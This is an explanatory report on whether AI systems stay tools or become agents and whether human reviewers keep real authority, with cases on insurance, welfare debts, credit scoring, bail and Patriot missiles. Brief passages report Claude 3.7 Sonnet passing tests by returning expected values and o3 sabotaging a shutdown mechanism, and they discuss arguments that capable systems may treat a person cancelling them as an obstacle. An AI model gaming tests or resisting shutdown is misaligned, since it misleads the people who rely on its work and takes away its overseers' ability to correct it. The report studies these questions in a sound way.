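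The claim that people want results also assumes that the agent knows which results they want. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI copies of people look for a partner on their behalf. The copies can search an unlimited pool, but they represent their owners with slight errors. If enough traits matter, a person does better by meeting just two people herself. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that AI that only gives advice will last longest where people's wishes are hard to put into an instruction.

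Competition can also change a system's design while leaving the user in charge. YouTube used to recommend videos with a model that predicted what a user would watch next, then switched to reinforcement learning, which takes account of what a recommendation leads the user to do later. According to Branwen, the lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". The system remained advisory, because users still pick what to watch, but it had become agentic. Branwen suspects that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, has changed in the same way, because Google presumably tests versions on its users and keeps those that increase traffic.

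### When review is worth its cost

The 117-fold gain ignores mistakes. A firm that counts them should keep the review if

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of a review.

Suppose reviewing a case costs $10, the AI gets 2% of cases wrong and the reviewer catches half of its errors. Review then prevents one error in every hundred cases, so it pays for itself if an error costs more than $1,000. The firm should drop review for online product descriptions, where a mistake might cost $50 and each review would be worth 50 cents, but keep it for mortgage contracts, where a mistake might cost $20,000 and each review would be worth $200.

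Now suppose the AI improves until it makes one error in 10,000 cases, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees one, catches only a fifth of them. Reviewing the mortgage contract is then worth 40 cents, while reviewing a bridge design whose failure would cost $50 million is still worth $1,000. High stakes can therefore justify a human check for a long time, but the stakes needed to justify it rise as the AI improves. The cost of a review also includes any losses from the delay. A firm will usually count only the losses it expects to bear, so if the borrower bears most of the cost of a mistake, the lender may drop a review that would be worth keeping if both parties' losses were counted.

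The formula also assumes that reviewers never turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the AI makes one error in 10,000 answers, and a reviewer catches a fifth of those errors but spoils one correct answer in 1,000, she adds about 50 errors for each one she removes. Higher stakes are then a reason to remove the review.

### Human partners in chess and elsewhere

Something like this happened in chess. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, helped introduce advanced chess, in which each player may consult a computer. Branwen recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s the players, who were not all grandmasters, mostly chose among moves that programs suggested, and their choices still helped them win. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament whose entrants included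 grandmasters with computers, and for years people cited the win as proof that people and machines do best together.

Branwen dates the change to around 2007. Games were increasingly lost through human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, sometimes just a click on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess is a favorable case for the machine, though, because everything relevant is on the board. A doctor, unlike a chess player, may have reason to overrule the software because she knows something that isn't in the patient's records.

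Experiments in other fields suggest that whether people and AI do better together depends on which was better to begin with. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two did alone. It tended to outperform both when the person was better alone, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also fell further short of the better partner on decisions than on creating things such as text. Comparing them with the better partner is a demanding test, since a hospital may not know in advance whether its doctors or its software will be better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they tested much weaker systems than today's. If the pattern holds, there are now more tasks on which adding a person makes the results worse than the AI's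 alone.

Newer evidence comes from mathematics, though nobody has collected it under controlled conditions. Early in 2026 OpenAI attempted First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose answers mathematicians had kept unpublished. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* calls these attempts a "chaotic sprint" in which people prompted the model in ways that broke the rules. It also reports that OpenAI then believed a newer model could manage with a simple prompting strategy. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, says that people worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts. By October OpenAI said that almost all of several hundred results had each come from a single prompt. People's part in the work shrank within months, whereas in chess this took roughly a decade. But OpenAI chose which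 results to publish, and it has not shown that an expert's guidance would have added nothing.

### Acting in order to learn

Branwen's argument about intelligence starts from the fact that some data are much more informative than others. Suppose a chemist wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a compound breaks down. She needs about a thousand tests if she has to plan them all in advance, but only about ten if she can choose each test after seeing the last result, starting at 500 and then moving to 250 or 750.

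Branwen argues that making choices helps an AI system at every level. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to keep computing. During training, a program can choose which examples to learn from, or even how to design the next network. A system that interacts with the world can run experiments. If each of these choices improves the answers, a system that can't make them will do worse than one that can, even at answering questions.

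Most of these choices have little to do with the agency that worries people. A language model weights some words more heavily than others, which Branwen lists as an action, but this doesn't give the model any aim outside the calculation. Scientist AI's design also allows such choices.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, illustrates the argument that agents will displace tools. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of human players, then had it play against itself, which raised it from professional to superhuman level. It could explore positions that never came up in the human games, and losing a simulated game had almost no consequences. Developers can do something similar in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. They can't let a system learn to run a hospital through mistakes that kill patients, so the argument is weaker there.

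Branwen could reply that records of what good doctors did are a poor substitute, because experts avoid the worst mistakes, so the records show little about how to recover from them. Go programs trained only on human games can respond badly to a strategy so poor that no person would play it. A system that never acts may be safe in one respect and still give dangerous advice when something unusual happens.

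### The superset proof

The essay also gives what it calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can do anything a tool does. It is therefore better than the tool if acting helps, and equal to it otherwise.

Branwen's argument applies only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploring. With limited data or money, a narrower system may do better, and Drexler expected such systems to win commercially.

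The proof also leaves out safety and trust, because it only compares how well two systems can do a task. An employee who may sign the company's checks can do everything that an employee without that power can do, since she can choose not to sign any. The same reasoning would imply that no company should restrict who signs. Companies do restrict it, because they can't be sure that she won't sign and watching her costs money.

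AI also raises the problem of stating the goal. Hadfield and Koh compare this to writing a contract, which can't cover every situation, and conclude that although AI agents are optimizers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". A buyer may therefore prefer a system that can't act over a slightly better one that could act but so far hasn't. The proof shows that the best possible agent would be no worse at the task, but buyers have to choose among the agents that companies sell, and may find it hard to tell good ones from bad ones.

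### Tools that recommend agents

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who worked on AI risk at Oxford, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a good enough tool would recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose a user asks it for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources she controls. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step wouldn't have to be explicit. The plan might just lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

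One reader objected that a tool told to do something limited and then stop would remain a tool, because an agent with a lasting goal wouldn't stop. The answer was that a tool can suggest a plan and then stop, and the plan can still be to build an agent. The objection is right that the tool would stop, but its owner could still carry out the plan. Armstrong conceded that he could be certain of the argument only in a toy example, and that working out how far it applies to real systems would take much longer.

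The argument applies better to a program that searches for the best plan, like the one Karnofsky sketched, than to a predictor that estimates probabilities. Even when such a program recommends an agent, the advice may be honest. A firm that asks a chatbot how to process 50,000 invoices by Friday may well be told to use an agent, and a human consultant might say the same. Armstrong goes further when he calls the tool "motivated" to have people make it an agent. That would require the tool to choose its words for their effect on the reader, which the program Karnofsky sketched does not do.

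Another reader asked how anyone would stop people from adding agency in small steps that each seem like a good idea at the time. This route is more likely, and it does not require the machine to have any motive. It is similar to Branwen's economic argument.

### Whether long tasks require wanting

Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book on the dangers of AI with Yudkowsky, thinks that being able to finish long tasks and seeming to want things are more or less the same ability. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably describe it as having a goal. He means only that the system reaches the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, and he makes no claim about whether it has feelings.

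Long projects run into problems nobody planned for, so a system that can complete them must keep returning to its target when something gets in the way. Soares adds, with less argument, that this target may not be the one its developers trained it to pursue. For example, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people ended up wanting things like good meals and admiring friends, and they invented birth control, which reduces the number of descendants they leave.

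*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It book website, gives an early example of training producing an unintended result. Anthropic found that its 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. Neither users nor engineers had asked for this, but training had rewarded models for passing the tests.

One reply is that the main claim is true largely by definition, and Soares himself calls it almost tautological. If "wanting" just means steering reliably toward an outcome, a system that finishes long tasks wants things, but it doesn't follow that the system would resist being switched off. A builder who works around late deliveries and a burst pipe to finish a kitchen will still stop when the customer cancels the job. Soares answers that a system good at removing obstacles may treat the person who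 cancels as another obstacle. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down. Such experiments show that a capable model can behave this way, but not that every system able to do long tasks must.

People can also put the persistence outside the model. Ordinary software could keep the list of unfinished steps and send the model a series of short questions. The whole system would still return to its target after every setback, so Soares could fairly say that it wants something in his sense. But people could read the target in the software and delete it.

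### Two mathematical results of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, produced by an internal model that it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Each result took about three hours of computing on average and cost, by the paper's very rough estimate, $100 to $1,000. More than 40% of the results came with proofs that a computer could check completely. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the results.

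A month earlier, OpenAI had produced a result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American's report that this took a swarm of 10,000 agents and millions of dollars in computing power. Most of the October results, by contrast, needed one agent and one prompt, though OpenAI used some other procedure for a major result about the Riemann zeta function.

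The October results therefore show that many hard problems don't need a team of agents or a person to steer the work, but not that a non-agentic system could have solved them. A model that works for hours after one prompt, trying one approach after another, is pursuing a goal over many steps, even if its only output is a paper.

Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and Anthropic later used AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents finished the work in 11 days in August 2026, writing 13 million lines of code and proving about 30,000 intermediate theorems. People contributed a one-line statement of the goal and occasional remarks about priorities, such as asking the agents to finish one theorem soon.

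No person could have approved each step, because the agents proved a theorem about every 31 seconds, day and night. At ten minutes per theorem, a full-time reviewer would have needed about two and a half years. Lean made that review unnecessary because it catches nearly all errors with almost no effort. Very few fields have a comparable check. In lending, for example, no program can prove that a lender was right to refuse a loan.

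Even in mathematics the check isn't perfect. In September the security firm Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that a bug in Lean let a bogus proof of the same theorem pass. Anthropic had also run its own proof through two independent checkers.

The run gives Soares some support. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts in which agents drop a route after another agent finds a mistake, or get stuck and reach the same result another way. This is the persistence he describes, and here the agents were pursuing a target that people had typed in. The excerpts can't rule out stranger behavior, since Claude, the model behind the agents, chose most of them.

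But persistence wasn't enough. In the first attempts the agents lost track of the project and, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), duplicated work. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that kept a graph of which theorems depended on which others, so that each agent could see what to try next. Ordinary software that people could inspect therefore helped make an 11-day task possible. A job of this size probably needed many systems working in parallel, but it is less clear how much freedom each of them needed.

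Both results also leave open whether developers can get this ability without training for it with rewards. In 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems with no tools or internet access. OpenAI's mathematicians were using the model as a tool, since it had almost no way to act on the world and people could read its proofs before doing anything with them. But its developers had not trained it as a tool. According to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI credited the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer.

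Like a chess engine, such a model fails to be a mere tool only because of its design. That is some evidence for Branwen's view that the best advisers will come from the same training as agents, but it isn't decisive because nobody has yet tried the alternative at a comparable scale. A fair test would be to train a predictor like LawZero's with as much data and computing power as OpenAI's model, then give both the same 4,000 problems.

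## Whether the person with the final say makes the decision

Paying someone to review an AI system's work makes sense only if she catches enough of its errors, which depends on how carefully she checks. If the system is nearly always right, she has little reason to check carefully. She may go on signing every decision even though the system's output determines almost all of them.

People deferred to their advisers long before AI, and an economic model from the 1990s shows when it is sensible to do so.

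### A manager and a well-informed adviser

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a principal who has the right to decide and a subordinate who looks into the options and recommends one. The paper calls the subordinate an agent, but this report uses "adviser" to avoid confusion with AI agents. Several projects look alike at first, and some are so bad that neither person would want to choose blindly.

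The principal learns what each project would bring with probability E, and the adviser does so with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks her favorite, which is worth B to her. If only the adviser is informed, he recommends his own favorite, which is worth αB to her on average. Here α measures how far they share interests, and in the simplest case it is the chance that they prefer the same project. She accepts his recommendation because it is better for her than guessing or doing nothing. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

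Becoming informed takes effort. Aghion and Tirole leave the cost of effort general, but suppose it is BE²/2, so that each further step toward certainty costs more than the last. The principal's expected payoff is then

EB + (1 − E)eαB − BE²/2.

She should increase her effort until the gain from a little more of it, B − αeB, equals the extra cost, BE. This gives

E = 1 − αe.

The adviser effectively decides whenever he is informed and the principal is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. The table compares two advisers who each share 90% of the principal's interests (α = 0.9).

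| | e = 0.5 | e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal is informed and decides** | 55% | 14.5% |
| **Adviser effectively decides** | 22.5% | 81% |
| **Neither is informed** | 22.5% | 4% |
| **Principal's payoff** | 0.60B | 0.87B |

Her right to overrule him is the same in both columns. With the better adviser, she is better off but rarely knows enough to use that right, so she can lose real authority without being lazy or tricked. But she also approves more projects that she would have rejected if she had looked into them. In the simplest case, these rise from about 2% of all decisions to about 8%. Like a lender's decision about whether to keep a review, the calculation leaves out losses to other people, such as borrowers or patients.

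A heavy workload has a similar effect. Suppose the principal supervises ten advisers who are each informed only half the time, and the same cost formula applies to the total attention she gives them. Her chance of being informed about any one case falls from 55% to 5.5%, and each adviser effectively decides 47% of the time instead of 22.5%. Real authority has passed to mediocre advisers because she has too little time. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports an extreme allegation of this kind from a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna. According to the complaint, Cigna's doctors could use a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one per second, which, if true, means nobody was reading them.

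Urgency also shifts real authority to the adviser. When waiting costs money, the principal stops checking sooner, and if she trusts the adviser enough, she doesn't check at all. This matters even more in military targeting.

Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often the principal overrules her adviser, but warn that the adviser may hold back proposals he expects her to reject. Software doesn't usually do that, but the count can still mislead. A reviewer who agrees with a system 99% of the time may have carefully checked a system that is right 99% of the time, or she may have checked nothing. A better measure is how often she overrules the system when it is wrong.

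### When the adviser is a machine

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a human adviser works harder when his boss interferes less, so she may want to leave some decisions to him, or even take on more subordinates than she can properly supervise. She would not have this reason to delegate to an AI system, which does the work without such encouragement.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to a firm that has both an AI system and a human employee. The AI has a fixed probability of learning the best option, at no extra cost, and then picks what the firm would prefer. The employee has to make an effort to learn anything, and her interests differ somewhat from the firm's. The firm decides which of them gets the final say.

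The employee tries less hard as the AI improves, because her own work is less likely to matter. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". Giving her the final say helps but doesn't remove the problem, because she can still fall back on the AI when its choice would suit her well enough.

The loss can be large. In one simple version of the model, the employee always learns the answer when she works alone, and the firm gets 0.9B because her preferences don't quite match its own. If the firm adds an AI that learns the answer 44% of the time and gives it the final say, the employee's chance of learning the answer falls to 56%, and the firm gets only about 0.72B. The AI has to learn the answer about 89% of the time before the firm does better than it would with no AI. Real employees are less reliable when they work alone, so the exact figures mean little, but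 the example shows how a fairly good system can make an organization's decisions worse.

The model implies, oddly, that a firm might want worse software. Athey and colleagues describe "unreliable AI", which a firm keeps less accurate than it could be so that the employee stays alert. They also describe "antagonistic AI", which a firm biases toward options the employee dislikes, so that she has a reason to find a better one first. Presumably few managers would buy either on purpose. Airports keep screeners alert in a more practical way, by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures they examine.

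Athey and colleagues assume that the AI has no goals the firm doesn't share. That may be roughly true of a system a firm has built for itself, but shared goals make the patient or borrower harder to protect. If a system perfectly served an insurer's interest in short hospital stays, the insurer would have no reason to check it, though the doctor who has to sign the refusal to cover a longer stay might have a very good one.

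### Bias, targets and blame

In both models, people know how good their adviser is and check its advice as much as is worthwhile. Psychologists have found that people often check less than that, a tendency called automation bias when the adviser is a machine.

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. Those without a computer aid noticed 97% of the events they were supposed to respond to. Those with an aid that was usually right noticed only 59% of the events it failed to flag, although they had the same gauges in front of them.

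Training doesn't necessarily stop people from deferring to a machine. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, giving them suggestions that they were told came from an AI system. The researchers had made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the images. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group did better, but still fell from 82% to 45%.

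People can also rely on algorithms too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. So automation bias isn't fixed, and it probably depends on which mistakes people have seen. Adding an explanation may not solve the problem. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI.

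An organization can also make its staff follow a machine they don't trust. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), an organization's rules can give authority to a machine's outputs. For example, a manager might reward employees whose decisions match the system's figures, or set a daily quota that leaves no time to question them. An employee who needs the job may then follow the system while believing it is often wrong, so training her to be more skeptical would change her decisions very little.

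Blame can have the same effect without any written rule. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability p that the system is wrong. If she cares mainly about avoiding blame, she will overrule it only if

p × blame for following bad advice > (1 − p) × blame for overruling good advice.

If she would be blamed equally for overruling good advice and following bad advice, she overrules the system whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. But if overruling good advice brings nine times as much blame, she has to be more than 90% sure that the system is wrong. She could be right to doubt it in most cases and still never overrule it.

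Blame can also make people less willing to follow a system's advice, which matters for the judges discussed below. All of these pressures can affect the same reviewer, so her agreement with the system doesn't show why she agreed.

### nH Predict and UnitedHealth

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that older Americans can choose instead of the government's Medicare insurance. UnitedHealth, the largest seller of these plans, uses its subsidiary naviHealth to manage patients' care after they leave the hospital. A naviHealth system called nH Predict compares a patient with earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how many days she will spend in a nursing facility.

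In 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. According to Potter, Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage.

UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar staff) can approve coverage, but only about 122 doctors can deny it. The coordinators pass a case to one of these doctors when they aren't sure that care is necessary. The company says that the doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and don't rely on nH Predict.

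Even on this account, the system has some influence. Coordinators use it to help set the date for reviewing whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, though the company says the coordinators make the final choice of date. A patient with an estimate of 17 days may therefore face a review, and possibly a refusal, earlier than one with an estimate of 30. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* argues that an actor who controls which evidence or alternatives people see can shape a decision without having the right to approve it. Controlling when people review a case could have a similar effect.

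Targets would make the influence much stronger. Potter, citing the medical news site STAT, says that naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days nH Predict had projected, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. A coordinator can't deny coverage, but she can stop approving it and send the case to a doctor. Such a target would give her a reason to do this around the day the system had projected.

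*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives some supporting evidence. In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, nH Predict projected that one patient would need 16.6 days of care, and her lawyer said naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day. The report found that UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4% of requests for admission to nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests.

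The rise in refusals is weaker evidence against nH Predict than it looks. Those refusals concerned whether patients could enter a facility, while Lokken's case concerns how long the insurer would pay for him to stay. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admissions in May 2023. According to a July letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), the refusal rate in June 2024 was 12.9%, slightly higher than before. If UnitedHealth did stop then, something other than nH Predict, such as a stricter policy, was keeping refusals high.

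The same letter reports that UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the refusals that patients appealed. This is strong evidence that many first decisions were bad, but the figure again concerns admissions, and patients who appeal are probably those with the best cases. The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" has a similar weakness. Potter traces it to the lawsuit, where the figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The lawsuit also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

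Another of the company's systems shows how hard it can be to interpret such evidence. In 2021 an internal committee heard that, in tests, a model for sorting requests had made reviews faster and increased refusals, although clinicians still made the decisions. According to the minutes, refusals rose because reviewers found evidence against the treatment that they had previously missed. The system may have improved the reviewers' judgment, or they may have stopped looking for evidence in support of the treatment. Only an independent check of the cases could show which.

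The lawsuit has not resolved whether nH Predict made the decisions. The judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 but let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract, which said that clinical staff and physicians would decide. *Order* (2026), issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, required the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff involved, but expressly left the main question for later. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed in August, indicates that expert reports and the request to make the case a class action were still to come.

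If STAT's reporting is right, targets and the threat of discipline were the main reasons staff followed the system's projections. The company says the system only helped to organize reviews that doctors then carried out properly. The documents the court has ordered should help to decide which account is right, because they may show what happened to staff who departed from the projections.

### Robodebt

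Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on simple arithmetic and didn't involve AI in any modern sense. The welfare agency pays benefits fortnightly and reduces them when people earn money. To find overpayments, its software divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported.

This works for someone with a steady wage but fails for anyone whose work is irregular. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. She has earned A$26,000, which the software averages to A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year. It therefore counts A$1,000 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work.

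Staff had previously investigated mismatches with tax data, often by asking employers for records. Under the automated scheme, introduced in 2016, the agency instead told people to explain the mismatch themselves, and if they didn't, it could use the averages to calculate a debt. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. People who had kept their old payslips could get the debt corrected, but many people hadn't kept them or didn't understand what the agency was asking for.

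Others could overrule the software too. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, found that averaging couldn't prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the issue before a court, but the department didn't appeal against such rulings and carried on with other people's cases. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the law. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based only on averaging was unlawful. A Federal Court judge later put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion at least, claimed from about 433,000 people.

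Automation bias explains little of this. People had repeatedly told the officials in charge that the method was wrong, so they weren't deferring to a well-informed adviser. The officials had also promised large budget savings that depended on the method. The software in effect decided individual cases because officials and ministers had removed the step at which an employee would have investigated. In 2023 a royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and blamed the people who had created and defended it.

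Robodebt therefore partly supports both sides of the argument about tools. An instrumentalist can point out that people chose the policy and kept real authority over it throughout. But their authority did not help the student with the false debt, because nobody who had it looked at her case unless she forced them to.

### The credit score that counted as a decision

Bank staff who received a SCHUFA score had little reason to look further and, as far as the court papers show, no target to meet. The score gave them information they couldn't easily find themselves, since SCHUFA held data from many other firms and kept its formula secret. They could look at an applicant's salary, but they couldn't tell whether the score already reflected what they found. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, becoming informed was so difficult that accepting the recommendation was usually the best they could do.

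Wrongly granting a loan probably also had worse consequences than wrongly refusing one. A bank can lose most of the money it lends to someone who defaults, but if it turns away a good customer, it loses only the profit on that loan and may never find out. A loan officer who approves an applicant with a low score would have to explain herself if he defaulted, but nobody is likely to ask about the good customers she turned away.

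The Court of Justice of the European Union asked whether the bank "draws strongly" on the score, which is close to asking who has real authority. It didn't need to decide which of these forces was at work. The judges also worried that people would otherwise get no explanation, since the bank couldn't give one and SCHUFA would have no duty to.

### Judges who overruled the score

Judges in the United States have had algorithmic advice for many years and have often ignored it. Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that made judges consider a risk score before setting bail. The score estimated how likely a defendant was to miss a court date or commit another crime if released. For defendants at low or moderate risk, the default was release without payment, and a judge who wanted to set other terms had to give a reason.

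In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the results using records of more than a million criminal cases. If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have gone free without paying at the first decision, but only 29% did. The law changed judges' behavior at first, but they gradually returned to their old habits. The share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly.

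Judges in Kentucky often made these decisions in a few minutes, after a phone call with a court officer. Aghion and Tirole's account of urgency implies that they would accept the score, but lack of time didn't make them do so. They may have thought they already knew enough, since they had been setting bail for years and had the charge in front of them.

The risk of blame also gave Kentucky's judges, who have to win elections, a reason to depart from the advice. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the case may be on the local news, but if she jails someone who would have done no harm, nobody can prove it. The score mostly recommended release, so the cautious course was usually to overrule it, whereas in the SCHUFA case the cautious course was to follow the score.

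Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in the early 2000s to identify people convicted of nonviolent crimes who could safely avoid prison. A worksheet gave points for things such as age, sex, employment and previous convictions. Judges didn't have to follow it. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that the score lengthened sentences for people with high scores and shortened them for people with low ones. But judges often departed from the recommendations, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

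The judges departed most systematically for young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so the worksheet gave them higher scores, but the judges treated them leniently, in keeping with a long tradition of seeing the young as less to blame. The score predicted only reoffending, while the judges also cared about what the defendant deserved. In the terms of the model, α was low, which gave the judges a good reason to decide for themselves.

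Leaving the final decision to judges didn't always improve it. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that Virginia's risk scores reduced reoffending, and they attribute part of this to judges' leniency toward young defendants, who had the highest risk. Some people would see that leniency as a failure and others as justice. Judges' overrides in Kentucky are harder to defend. The economist Alex Albright found that judges there were more likely to override a recommendation of lenient bail for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants.

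### What separates the cases

In every case, somebody had a legal way to reach a different outcome, so the right to overrule a system can't explain why some people overruled it so much more than others. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference either. Robodebt's averages were much less accurate than a tested risk score, but the agency acted on the averages while judges often ignored the score.

| | Who could overrule | What else they knew | What overruling cost them | How often they did |
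|---|---|---|---|---|
| **nH Predict** | Staff doctors, and coordinators by approving more days | The patient's records | Reportedly, discipline for staff who missed a target | Disputed |
| **Robodebt** | Recipients, staff and tribunals | Payslips, if anyone had kept them | For recipients, months of effort | Case by case, with no change to the scheme |
| **SCHUFA** | Bank staff | The applicant's own papers | Possible blame for a default | Almost never when the score was low |
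| **Kentucky** | Judges | The charge and years of experience | A stated reason | Usually |
| **Virginia** | Judges | The whole case | Very little | Often |

The judges had their own information, aims that the score didn't cover, and no manager who could discipline them for disagreeing. The bank staff had much less information, and the naviHealth coordinators, if the reports are right, had a manager who measured their agreement. Nobody can tell from five cases which of these differences matters most, because the judges had all three advantages at once. It would help to study officials who have good information but little independence. The nH Predict documents may eventually provide such a case, since the company's doctors could read patients' records but worked for the insurer.

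The comparison also suggests that a rule alone may not keep a person in charge. An organization that wants its staff to use their own judgment has to give them time and information, and must not punish them for exercising that judgment. This costs money, and organizations often buy the system to save money. Robodebt is the clearest example, because checking each debt properly would have removed much of the expected saving.

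nH Predict, Robodebt and SCHUFA show that a person can have the final say without making the decision, but they don't show how common this is. Lawyers and journalists found these cases because somebody had suffered harm. People rarely sue over a system that a clinic's staff ignore, or one whose advice the staff check carefully and usually accept because it is good. The studies of Kentucky and Virginia are less biased, because a change in the law led researchers to records from a whole state, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

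Those studies are limited in a different way, because the scores came from short checklists. A judge could see roughly what went into them and reasonably believe that she knew more. She may not believe that she knows more than a system that has read every document in the case and has rarely been wrong. The model implies that a sensible judge would then check less, unless the system's aims still differed from hers. A court could test whether judges were still deciding by occasionally giving them recommendations it knew to be wrong, in past cases where no defendant could be hurt, and counting how many judges noticed.

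## Military targeting under time pressure

Kentucky's judges often had only a few minutes to set bail, yet they usually overruled the risk score, perhaps because they thought they knew things the score didn't reflect. The crew of an air defense battery may have one minute to decide whether to fire, and they may die if they hesitate. Almost everything they know about a target comes from the system they are supposed to check. Rivalry adds to the pressure, because an army that carefully reviews every shot may lose to one that doesn't.

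### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army psychologist John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, in airspace full of other traffic, and the Army initially told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to work through each step.

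In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait. The computer of a Patriot air-defense battery identified enemy missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, were broad enough to cover types from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery also sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the jet's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew therefore saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them.

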